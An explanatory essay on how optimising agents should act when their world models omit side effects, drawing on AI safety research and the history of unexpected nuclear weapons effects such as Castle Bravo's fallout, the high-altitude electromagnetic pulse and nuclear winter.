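# How powerful optimisers should act when their models of side effects are known to be incomplete

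## What does it mean for an optimiser's model of side effects to be incomplete?

Many automated systems, such as route planners and chess programs, predict the results of their available actions and pick the action with the best predicted result. The predictions cover only what the system's model contains, and no model contains all the consequences of a real action. Usually somebody notices the missing consequence and corrects the model, but that fails when the damage is permanent. Human experts face the same problem. For example, the designers of nuclear weapons missed or underestimated several of the largest effects of their devices. AI safety researchers have stated the problem most precisely. They ask how a system should act when its designers, or the system itself, know that its model has gaps but not what is missing.

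### Optimisers and world models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, a scoring rule that the system represents explicitly. A planning algorithm that runs through candidate plans and keeps the best one meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search through anything, so the optimiser in that case is the person who designed the cap.

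To score a plan before carrying it out, the optimiser needs a world model, its internal means of predicting what will follow from each action. The usual formal setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. In the set-up of Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the agent takes an action at each time step $t$, and the environment returns an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after any history of events. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, and a world model is the agent's candidate for what $\nu$ is. The value of a policy is the reward to expect from it, averaged over everything that might happen and weighted by probability:

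$$V(\pi, \nu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t r_t + w_{t+1} r_{t+1} + w_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what could happen from step $t$ onward when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, given the history so far. The weights $w$, which add up to 1, set how much each future reward counts.

An agent can consider several world models instead of relying on one. It gives each model a starting probability and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's probability by how well that model predicted what then happened and rescales the results to sum to one. The agent scores a policy by its average value across the models, weighted by their current probabilities. This works well when the agent is unsure which of the listed models is right. But a model that starts at probability zero stays there, because Bayes' rule only multiplies. Cohen and colleagues mention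 this as the one exception to the rule that a Bayesian agent never entirely gives up a true hypothesis. If the true model is missing from the list, evidence for it raises the probability of whichever listed model fits that evidence best, even if the fit is poor.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change in the world that an agent causes but that was not part of its goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls a side effect negative when it is undesired, and attributes such effects to actions that affect aspects of the environment the agent's model and objective do not cover. Its example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but soaks pedestrians when it drives through puddles, because driving fast through them is optimal given the information it has.

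The later paper *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) includes "unmodeled" in its definition of a negative side effect. Keeping the two ideas separate is more useful here, because an agent can predict a side effect and cause it anyway. An unmodelled effect is a real consequence that the world model leaves out or gets badly wrong. The paper's standard example is a robot that pushes a box across a room by the quickest route and dirties a rug, because its model omits the effect on the rug. The robot can learn from complaints and plan a new route. The paper covers only tolerable harms like this one, and its remedies rely on gathering information about the harm after deployment, which is acceptable when the harm is as minor as a dirty rug.

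*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) concludes that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete and partly incorrect model, for two reasons. First, nobody can list all the consequences of an action (AI researchers call this the ramification problem), or all the conditions an action needs in order to work. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tail pipe that isn't blocked by a potato. Second, the error of a learned model grows roughly with its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to predict well.

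### The irrigation agent

Suppose an agent manages irrigation for a coastal farm that pumps its water from an aquifer. Its objective is to maximise the total harvest over the next thirty years. The current pumping has gone on for decades without trouble and yields 100 units a year. A new scheme would pump much harder and yield 110. The agent can also leave the pumps off or hand the decision to a human overseer.

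The world model has no variable for seawater, but under the new scheme seawater begins to seep into the aquifer, and in the sixth year the salt permanently ruins the soil.

| Choice this year | Thirty-year harvest in the model | Thirty-year harvest in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pumping | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Adopt the new scheme | 3,300 | 550 |
| Leave the pumps off, then return to present pumping | 2,900 | 2,900 |
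| Ask the overseer | Depends on the answer | Depends on what the overseer knows |

The figures are invented, but they show that even a small probability of seawater would change the decision. If the agent gave the seawater a probability $p$, the new scheme would be worth $3{,}300(1-p) + 550p$, which falls below 3,000 once $p$ passes about 11%. The agent gives it no probability because its model has no way to represent the risk, not because it weighed the risk and found it small. Worse, the first five harvests under the new scheme come in exactly as predicted, so each confirms the model.

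Leaving the pumps off means losing a year's crop, and inaction is much worse in some other settings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

### Three kinds of gap

The farm's model could miss the seawater in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

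The model might include the seawater but have a number wrong, such as the speed at which salt water moves through the rock. An agent can fix this by measuring the speed, and until then can allow for the error by trying a range of speeds in the model.

A model might also leave out a process that specialists know about. Perhaps any hydrologist could have warned the designers, but they never asked, or they dropped the process to keep the model small. Varying the model's numbers doesn't help here, because the equation that matters is missing. *Climate nonlinearities* (2022), a paper on simple climate models, separates parametric uncertainty (which numbers go into the equations) from structural uncertainty (which equations to use), and remarks that modellers often ignore structural uncertainty because it is harder to characterise. The paper compares six versions of an equation for global temperature,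 giving them equal probability at the start and updating on temperatures from 1850 to 2020. The best version ended with 45% of the probability, and the other five shared the rest. For the temperature in 2100 on one emissions pathway, the choice of equation added about twice as much uncertainty as the numbers inside the best version. A forecaster who used only that version and varied its numbers would have published a range about a third as wide as it should have been.

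Somebody had thought to write down each of the six equations. In the remaining case, nobody involved has thought of seawater in the aquifer at all. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it is the subject of Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). In their sense, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of something because it lacks the concept or because it is absent-minded. Unawareness is also relative to an agent, so a hydrologist may know about the seawater even if it plays no part in the agent's deliberation. The problem is harder when nobody the agent could consult knows about it either.

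In the Bayesian scheme, a possibility the optimiser hasn't conceived of is a model missing from its list, and no amount of data will add it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* likewise distinguishes between two problems that agents with limited computing power may have, being unsure about the hypotheses they have and failing to conceive of a relevant one.

An agent with an incomplete model may still be able to tell when the model is likely to miss something. Steele and Stefánsson find this puzzling, because growth in awareness always comes as a surprise, yet people apparently learn to recognise the situations in which such surprises are likely. A farm manager who has never heard of seawater intrusion can still see that the new scheme would pump at rates nobody has tried on this coast, and could set aside some probability for "something else". It is much harder to say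 what the harvest would be in that case, and without that figure the expected value of the new scheme is undefined.

### Not knowing what will happen, and not knowing what people mind

An agent can also go wrong even when it predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that observes the scratch it has left on a wall but does not recognise the scratch as undesirable. This is ignorance of values, because the agent knows what its action causes but not how much people would mind. Ignorance of dynamics is not knowing what the action causes. The same article gives an example from Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. The developers later added this knowledge.

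Lindner and colleagues supply a test for whether a side effect comes from a faulty objective or from ignorance of dynamics. They consider only side effects that would still occur if an oracle provided the best possible policy for the given reward. If the farm's objective counted only this year's harvest, an oracle would adopt the new scheme despite the seawater, and the fault would lie in the objective. But the objective counts thirty years of harvests, so an oracle would never adopt the scheme. The irrigation agent has the right goal for the soil and is ignorant only of the dynamics.

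This matters because many proposed remedies treat only ignorance of values. Lindner and colleagues split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how to treat the rest of the environment, and designers find the second part very hard to write down. An impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score according to how much it changes things, is a rough substitute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for it on the grounds that people already find the environment fairly good, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. That seems a sensible default for the scratched wall, where the agent can see the change and only needs to be told, or assume, that it is unwelcome. Other methods have the agent list the features its plan would alter and ask a person which of them it may touch. Both kinds of method require the agent to represent the thing it is going to change,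 so the irrigation agent, whose model leaves out salt, can neither penalise a change in salt level nor ask about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point about penalties that measure lost abilities or lost future tasks, which assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviation.

### Why one permanent mistake defeats trial and error

An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it with acceptable effort and expense within the time that matters. Breaking a vase is irreversible in this sense, but marking a wall is not, because someone can repaint it, even if the robot can't. Salt might wash out of the farm's soil in a few centuries, but the damage is still irreversible for an objective that covers thirty years.

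The usual way to improve an incomplete model is to act and observe what happens. The theory behind this approach mostly assumes that the agent can recover from whatever it tries. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls this assumption ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. The paper notes that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any reasonable extent.

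*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If it ignores an action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a good result without further assumptions or outside help. Some guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has picked the bad action fully meets that standard, because every action still open to it is equally poor.

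Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that explore thoroughly. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best attainable from its current position. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for every event, with probability 1, either the event will happen or the agent will permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem applies in the limit of infinite time, so it does not show that a little experimenting would ruin a farm within thirty years, but it does rule out "explore until you are sure" as a general policy.

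Permanent losses also change how outcomes should be combined over time. When rewards are added, a good year can make up for a bad one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances together. A farm with a 99% chance of avoiding ruin each year has about a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, and an unusually good harvest in one of those years doesn't raise that chance.

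*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves an apparently reassuring result about agents that discover states they had never conceived of. The agent gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from there. Its average shortfall per episode against the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof needs what the paper calls a homeland condition, under which an unknown state is, with high probability, worth no more than the average known one. This condition doesn't limit how bad an unknown state can be. The agent also returns to the same starting state after every episode, so the result doesn't cover damage that carries over from one episode to the next, such as the farm's aquifer turning to salt.

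## Which effects of nuclear weapons were discovered by accident?

The designers of nuclear weapons could also calculate only some of the effects, and they learned the rest by exploding devices and measuring what happened. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), published by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concludes that much of this knowledge was "gained by chance" and lists the surprises. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as expected and contaminated 7,000 square miles of ocean. Explosions high above the Pacific created a belt of charged particles around the Earth, blacked out radio links and sent out pulses that disrupted electrical equipment.

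The accidental discoveries resulted from several different mistakes. Physicists had predicted both fallout and an electromagnetic pulse before the first test in 1945. They mostly misjudged how large an effect would be or how far it would reach. Only the pulse from a high-altitude explosion seems to have come from a process that nobody had thought of.

### What physicists had predicted

In March 1940, two physicists in Britain set out how a uranium bomb could work. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) warned that the wind would carry away some of the radioactivity, which might kill people several miles away. They concluded that a country probably couldn't use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. They also wanted teams with measuring instruments, in lead-armoured vehicles, to find out where the danger zone ended. Frisch and Peierls were considering a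 bomb equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite. The 1954 Castle Bravo test was 15,000 times as powerful, so their estimate of "several miles" can't be judged against it.

Enrico Fermi foresaw the electromagnetic pulse before Trinity, the first nuclear test. He calculated that gamma rays from the explosion would disturb the electric field of the air about as much as a large bolt of lightning. According to the official technical history of the test, quoted in Emanuelson's *EMP History*, the staff shielded every signal line, many of them twice, and still lost many of their records to stray signals.

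### Castle Bravo: the yield

The United States exploded the nuclear device Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954, local time. Its yield was 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency puts the forecast yield at about 8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* at 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6. Bravo was therefore roughly two to three times as powerful as its designers expected.

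The usual explanation is that the designers wrongly treated the lithium-7 in the fuel as inert. The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). When a neutron hits lithium-6, the other natural isotope of lithium, the atom splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Lithium-7 makes up more than 92% of natural lithium and is expensive to remove. According to Brookings, the fuel in Bravo was only 40% lithium-6. A fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and this frees another neutron, which can make still more tritium from the lithium-6.

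Physicists knew very little about this reaction. A Los Alamos scientist published the first observation of it on the day of the test. By July, his colleagues' estimate of how readily it happens had risen more than sixfold.

The story that lithium-7 caused Bravo's unexpectedly large yield is apparently false, though it would have been an ideal example of an omitted process. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos codes show lithium-7 contributing only a little to the yield. This surprised them enough to ask the Livermore laboratory for an independent check, and Livermore's codes gave similar results. Their article doesn't include the calculation, so outsiders have to take it on trust, but agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than an often-repeated story. Bates and Chadwick suspect another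 weakness in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but think that nobody may ever learn the real reason.

Nobody can therefore say whether the designers had a number wrong or had left something out, but they had considered a yield this large. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test, cites a message that Los Alamos sent to the task force eleven days before the test. The message gave an upper limit that "is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had used an even higher limit to decide how far away aircraft had to stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

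### Castle Bravo: the fallout

Every nuclear weapon splits heavy atoms, and the fragments are radioactive. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises and crushes material and carries it upward as grains and dust, to which the radioactive fragments stick. Large grains fall within hours, while their radioactivity is still intense. Fine dust can stay in the stratosphere for months or years, losing radioactivity and spreading round the world. The danger of this fallout to people nearby depends largely on how big the grains are and where they start to fall.

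The Bravo bomb stood on a coral reef, and its fireball drew up about ten million tons of the reef. The task force expected the cloud to rise almost 100,000 feet, far into the stratosphere, and most of the debris there to stay up until it was harmless. The evidence for this was Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. Scientists who searched for Mike's fallout could account for only about 5% of the debris, so the rest seemed to have stayed up.

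The planners knew that they had little experience with such large explosions on the ground, and they added safety margins to the forecast:

| Assumption | Earlier practice | Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| Time during which significant fallout lands | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest grain counted | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres |
| Extra angle on each side of the danger zone | 10° | 15° |

All three margins changed numbers that were already in the model, but the mistake was in how the model represented the cloud. The planners assumed the fallout would come from a cylinder 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, but most of it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide that lay on top of the tropopause. Grains up to half a millimetre across fell from this cloud onto Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 miles away. At the planners' standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour, debris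 from the stratosphere would have taken more than 12 hours to come down, but dangerous fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap within 5 hours.

Extrapolation from a smaller test gave false reassurance too. Months before Bravo, scientists at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory took the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert and enlarged it to fit the Pacific devices. After the test they repeated the exercise with Bravo's true yield, using the rule that distances grow with the cube root of yield:

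$$\left(\frac{15{,}000}{1.1}\right)^{1/3} \approx 24$$

Even with the Nevada pattern stretched 24 times, the inhabited atolls lay well outside the hazardous area.

At least one specialist had seen a sign of the problem. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric part. The task force took this possibility seriously enough to reject a proposal from its weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, who wanted to relax the rules on wind direction because he expected the debris to stay up. But the planners calculated that any debris falling from the stratosphere would arrive late, thinly spread and weak, so they left it out of the forecast. Specialists therefore knew about stratospheric fallout but underestimated it.

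Two other explanations are common. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted, but Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the important high-altitude winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. The other explanation is that the yield was higher than expected. This made matters worse, but a later 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, so a Bravo of the expected size would probably have contaminated the same atolls.

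Kunkle and Ristvet wrote partly to answer accusations against the task force, so their judgement that it acted carefully deserves some suspicion. But their account of the cloud has independent support. After Bravo, scientists mapped the fallout from another large test by sampling seawater over a wide area, which nobody had tried before, and found the broad pattern that a stratospheric source would produce. In 1956 aircraft flew through the clouds of other megaton explosions and measured 5 to 10 times as much radiation in the head as in the stem.

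The fallout overexposed about 665 islanders, and the task force had to evacuate three atolls. Anyone who had stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgen of gamma radiation from Bravo, nearly a third of the dose that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls lethal. Radioactive iodine collected in the islanders' thyroid glands, especially the children's. The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 40 to 50 miles outside the closed area, and one of its crew later died. The people of Rongelap were at home when Bravo's fallout arrived, whereas the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before Mike in 1952, when nobody knew what fallout to expect from such a large explosion. It found no contamination on that atoll after Mike.

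Some of the harm was irreversible on any human timescale. The National Security Archive cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from US tests may account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, the estimate is 55%. The Rongelap community returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because long-lived radioactive material remained.

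### The electromagnetic pulse

*The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's 1977 handbook on nuclear weapons, explains how an explosion near the ground makes a pulse. Gamma rays knock electrons out of the surrounding air and drive them outward. The heavier, positively charged atoms lag behind, so for an instant the air near the explosion is positive and the air farther out is negative. A pulse leaves the region only because this separation isn't equal in all directions. The ground absorbs the gamma rays that go down, so the electrons that go up form a brief vertical current, which gives off radio waves much as an antenna does. Power lines, pipes and antennas pick up the pulse and carry it to any equipment attached to them.

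The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion near the ground weakens quickly with distance. Anything close enough to receive it at full strength also has to survive the blast, which helps to explain why test staff long treated the pulse as a nuisance to their instruments. In the early 1950s they began to suspect that it was causing equipment failures, but specialists did not recognise until around 1960 that it might threaten civilian and military systems in general. For explosions near the ground, Fermi and his successors identified the effect correctly but underestimated how much it mattered.

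When a weapon explodes more than about 19 miles up, the gamma rays that go down pass through very thin air until they reach a denser layer, on average 25 to 30 miles above the ground. There they knock electrons loose over an area hundreds of miles wide. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and electric charges give off radiation when they change direction. Each electron gives off very little, but a typical weapon sets about $10^{25}$ of them turning almost simultaneously, and their radiation adds up to a single pulse that lasts less than a microsecond.

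The strongest part of the pulse reaches every place with a line of sight to the explosion. If the explosion is at height $h$ and the Earth's radius is $R$, the affected circle has a radius, measured along the ground, of

$$d = R\,\arccos\!\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

A height of 50 miles gives a radius of roughly 600 miles. A height of 200 miles over the middle of the United States would put almost the whole country inside the circle.

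In Emanuelson's account, no American physicist understood this process until 1963. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, had written a classified theory of the high-altitude pulse in 1957 by extending what physicists knew about explosions lower in the atmosphere, but his estimate was more than a thousand times too small. The first measurement came in April 1958, when a balloon carried a 1.7-kiloton device to 85,000 feet. The test report called the signal "radically different from that expected". It began positive instead of negative, and most of it was at much higher frequencies than usual. Camera shutters failed at one of the two recording stations, where the signal would have gone far off the scale anyway. Because the data contradicted the accepted theory, physicists generally ignored them until tests in 1962 gave similar results.

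In 1963, Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos saw recordings from two of the 1962 tests and quickly worked out what was happening. His colleagues disagreed for a few days, then accepted his explanation. The factor of a thousand is hard to check because Emanuelson relies partly on Longmire's recollections and Bethe's paper is still classified. The 1958 report is better evidence because its writers recorded their surprise before anyone had an explanation.

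The electromagnetic pulse is the closest case in the record to the farm whose managers have never heard of seawater intrusion. Physicists knew that nuclear explosions produced pulses, that magnetic fields bend the paths of electrons, and that electrons radiate when their paths bend, but apparently nobody had put these facts together. Bethe's theory left out the process that produced most of the pulse, so no plausible values for the numbers in it would have given the right answer.

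### Starfish Prime and the street lights of Hawaii

Starfish Prime brought the high-altitude pulse to public attention. A missile from Johnston Island carried the 1.4-megaton warhead to a height of 400 kilometres, where it exploded. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency mistakenly dates the test to September 1962. *A "Quick Look" at the Technical Results of Starfish Prime* (Narin, 1962), which compiled the field data within about ten days of the explosion, gives the time as 11 p.m. on 8 July in Honolulu. Many accounts give the date as 9 July because they use universal time.

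The line of sight from 400 kilometres up extends about 2,200 kilometres along the ground, so it reached Honolulu, 1,445 kilometres away. Thirty strings of street lights on Oahu went out at once. People reported that hundreds of burglar alarms rang and that circuit breakers opened on power lines. The pulse also damaged a telephone company's microwave link.

The Hawaiian street lights became the standard example of what a pulse can do to a city. Some critics thought the figure of 30 failed strings was too high, while others pointed out that even 30 were a small part of the system and didn't amount to mass destruction. *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989) set out to settle the dispute. If the pulse was too weak to blow the fuses, something else must have blown them, but if it was very strong, the other lights should have failed too.

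About 1% of Oahu's street lights had gone out. The failures affected 30 strings of lights, far more than the 4 or so that a severe storm typically knocked out. No bulbs had burned out. Every failure was in a small disc-shaped fuse across the transformer that fed each string. Vittitoe then calculated the voltage that the pulse would have produced in one circuit known to have failed, on Ferdinand Street in Honolulu. The circuit's angle let the voltage build up as the pulse swept along it, and the pulse rose so fast that much of this buildup happened before the reflection from the ground could cancel it. The calculated voltage was right at the threshold for blowing the fuse, which is consistent with a few strings failing and most staying lit.

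Vittitoe's case is convincing, though he had detailed drawings for only one circuit. His result also explains why the damage in Hawaii is a poor guide to the damage elsewhere. According to calculations that Emanuelson cites, the field at Honolulu was about 5,600 volts per metre, but the same warhead would have produced 22,000 to 30,000 over the northern United States, where the Earth's magnetic field is stronger and lies at a different angle. The equipment of 1962 was also much tougher than the transistors and computers that replaced it.

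### The radiation belt

Starfish also left a great deal of radioactive debris in space. As the debris decayed, it gave off fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them. A trapped electron spirals along a magnetic field line, turns back where the field grows stronger towards the poles, and slowly drifts around the planet. Enough trapped electrons form a radiation belt that any satellite in low orbit may have to cross.

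The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls this probably the most extensive change people had yet made to the global environment. Natural processes removed 98% of the particles from the belt within a year, but instruments could still detect traces six or seven years later. Several satellites suffered severe electronic damage and failed early, and nobody in 1962 could repair a satellite in orbit. Heise's *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test* lists Telstar 1, an early communications satellite, among the losses.

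Physicists had foreseen in principle the artificial radiation belt that the Starfish Prime nuclear test created in 1962. The United States had deliberately made weaker belts in 1958 in Argus, a secret series of small high-altitude tests. The planners of the 1962 test understood the process but underestimated how strong the new belt would be and how much harm it would do.

### Effects that turned out smaller than expected

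The agency lists radio blackouts among the unexpected effects and says that explosions over the Pacific cut off communications for hours, up to 600 miles away. Long-distance, high-frequency radio relies on the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air, to reflect signals back to the ground. A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates extra charge lower down, where the air is dense enough to absorb the signals before they can return.

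By 1962 planners expected a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disrupt radio and radar, an effect that had first caught them by surprise. Measuring this disruption was one of the stated aims of Starfish, partly because planners hoped to blind an enemy's anti-missile radars with an explosion ahead of their own missiles. The disruption was "appreciably less than expected", according to Narin's preliminary report.

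Other fears proved unfounded. Pate, the weather officer who had wrongly trusted the stratosphere to hold the fallout, also believed that Mike had caused widespread changes in the weather and that a large explosion might set off a typhoon. Photographs of Mike showed no such change, and a study of the 1954 tests found some extra high cloud but no lasting disturbance. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, growing knowledge also ruled out some early speculation, such as the idea that fallout from a world war would kill everything on Earth. The newest danger in its report, damage to the ozone layer, was discovered through calculation rather than a test.

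## Which nuclear effects were found only by calculation, and how settled are they?

Scientists have had to calculate what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer and the climate, because no test could have shown it. Both effects depend on many explosions within a short time, and the effect on climate also depends on burning cities, whereas tests involved one or a few explosions at a time over desert, coral and ocean. Volcanoes, wildfires and the cities that burned in the Second World War have provided some evidence. Scientists' estimates have changed several times, and they still disagree about whether a small nuclear war would cool the whole planet.

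### Ozone loss

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball is so hot that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, and the fireball of a large weapon rises high enough to carry them into the ozone layer. There, each molecule can destroy many ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would destroy 30 to 70% of the northern hemisphere's ozone.

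Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, qualified this estimate in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Chemists had revised their models and now expected serious ozone loss only if the nitrogen oxides reached at least 80,000 feet. That would take at least 1,000 explosions of well over a megaton each, or possibly explosions at high altitude. The superpowers were also replacing their largest warheads with several smaller ones per missile. The Office still didn't rule out the danger, because past tests had produced too little data to check any model of the chemistry, and it expected the theory to change again.

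The theory later changed. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) describes a 2014 calculation by Mills and colleagues in which 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each destroy 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. Their total yield is 1.5 megatons, less than a six-thousandth of what the Academy had assumed. In this calculation, most of the ozone loss comes from the soot of burning cities, which absorbs sunlight and heats the air at an altitude of 50 to 60 km by more than 80°C, speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone.

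The move to smaller warheads was a good reason to worry less about nitrogen oxides from fireballs, but it had no bearing on soot, which the 1979 model did not include. The newer figures are also uncertain because they depend on a disputed amount of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also says that ozone studies have not properly treated the organic compounds in smoke.

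### How burning cities could cool the Earth

Soot also causes nuclear winter, a long global cooling after a nuclear war. The flash of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings and gas lines. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single fire that draws in air from all sides and sends it up in a strong column. Some of the fuel burns without enough oxygen and turns into soot, which the column carries upward.

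How long soot stays in the air and how far it spreads depend largely on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Higher up, the dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, so the smoke keeps rising. Researchers call this self-lofting. The stratosphere has no rain to remove the soot and little vertical mixing, so soot that reaches it can stay for years and spread around the world.

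The soot then absorbs sunlight that would have warmed the ground. Land cools quickly and the ocean more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops suffer from cold, drought and lack of light at once. In the calculation by Mills and colleagues, frosts shorten the growing season by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. The cooled ocean also keeps the surface cool after most of the soot has gone.

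Most studies of a full war between the United States and Russia assume 150 million tonnes of soot. In a simulation reported by Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, such a war lowers the average temperature by almost 10°C after two or three years. Sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% and precipitation by 58%.

Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, drew attention to the smoke in 1982, in a paper subtitled "Twilight at Noon". They calculated that fires in forests, cities and oil fields could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks. The next year Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (TTAPS) calculated that this smoke could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat that oceans supply to the land, so it overstated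 the cooling.

Ross's history of the debate, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), reports that large official studies later softened the most extreme forecasts but still predicted catastrophic cooling after a major war. Some researchers began to speak of a nuclear "fall", according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*.

### Why nobody calculated it sooner

Firestorms had destroyed Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima by August 1945, so it is surprising that the idea took until 1982. The way the US military estimated damage may partly explain the delay. The historian Lynn Eden argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that war planners counted damage from blast but not from fire, even though fire would often destroy a larger area. Her "very conservative" estimate is that firestorms would double the damage from modern weapons.

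*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises Eden's argument and publishes some of the documents behind it. The Air Force had concentrated on blast since the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and by the early 1950s its analysts could predict blast damage well. Each improvement gave them another reason to keep working on blast. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, staff made a house highly fire-resistant so that flames wouldn't spoil the blast measurements.

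The planners knew about fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm up to four miles out. In 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and President Eisenhower's science adviser both objected that the new national war plan ignored fire. The planning staff replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and continued to leave them out, in effect counting the uncertain damage as zero.

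Counting fire damage as zero is cautious for a planner who wants to be sure of destroying a target, since fire can only add to the damage, but it understates the harm a war would do. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, who cancelled research on fire damage in the early 1990s, took the planner's view. He said that "fire is gravy" and saw no need to measure it.

Peter Zimmerman, who reviewed Eden's book for Physics Today, objected that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Eden admits in *Response to My Critics* (2006) that specialists still disagreed about whether fire damage was predictable. She treated the question as settled because the physicists who thought so had convinced her. Her estimate of doubled damage is therefore open to dispute, but the case against using zero for fire damage doesn't depend on it, because the planners could have used a range.

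Eden's history is about damage to targets and doesn't explain why atmospheric scientists overlooked the smoke. The Academy's 1975 study estimated how much dust explosions would throw up and judged that its effect on the climate would probably stay within normal variation, but it left out smoke from fires. The scientists may have taken their list of weapons effects from specialists who left fire out of their calculations, but this is a guess.

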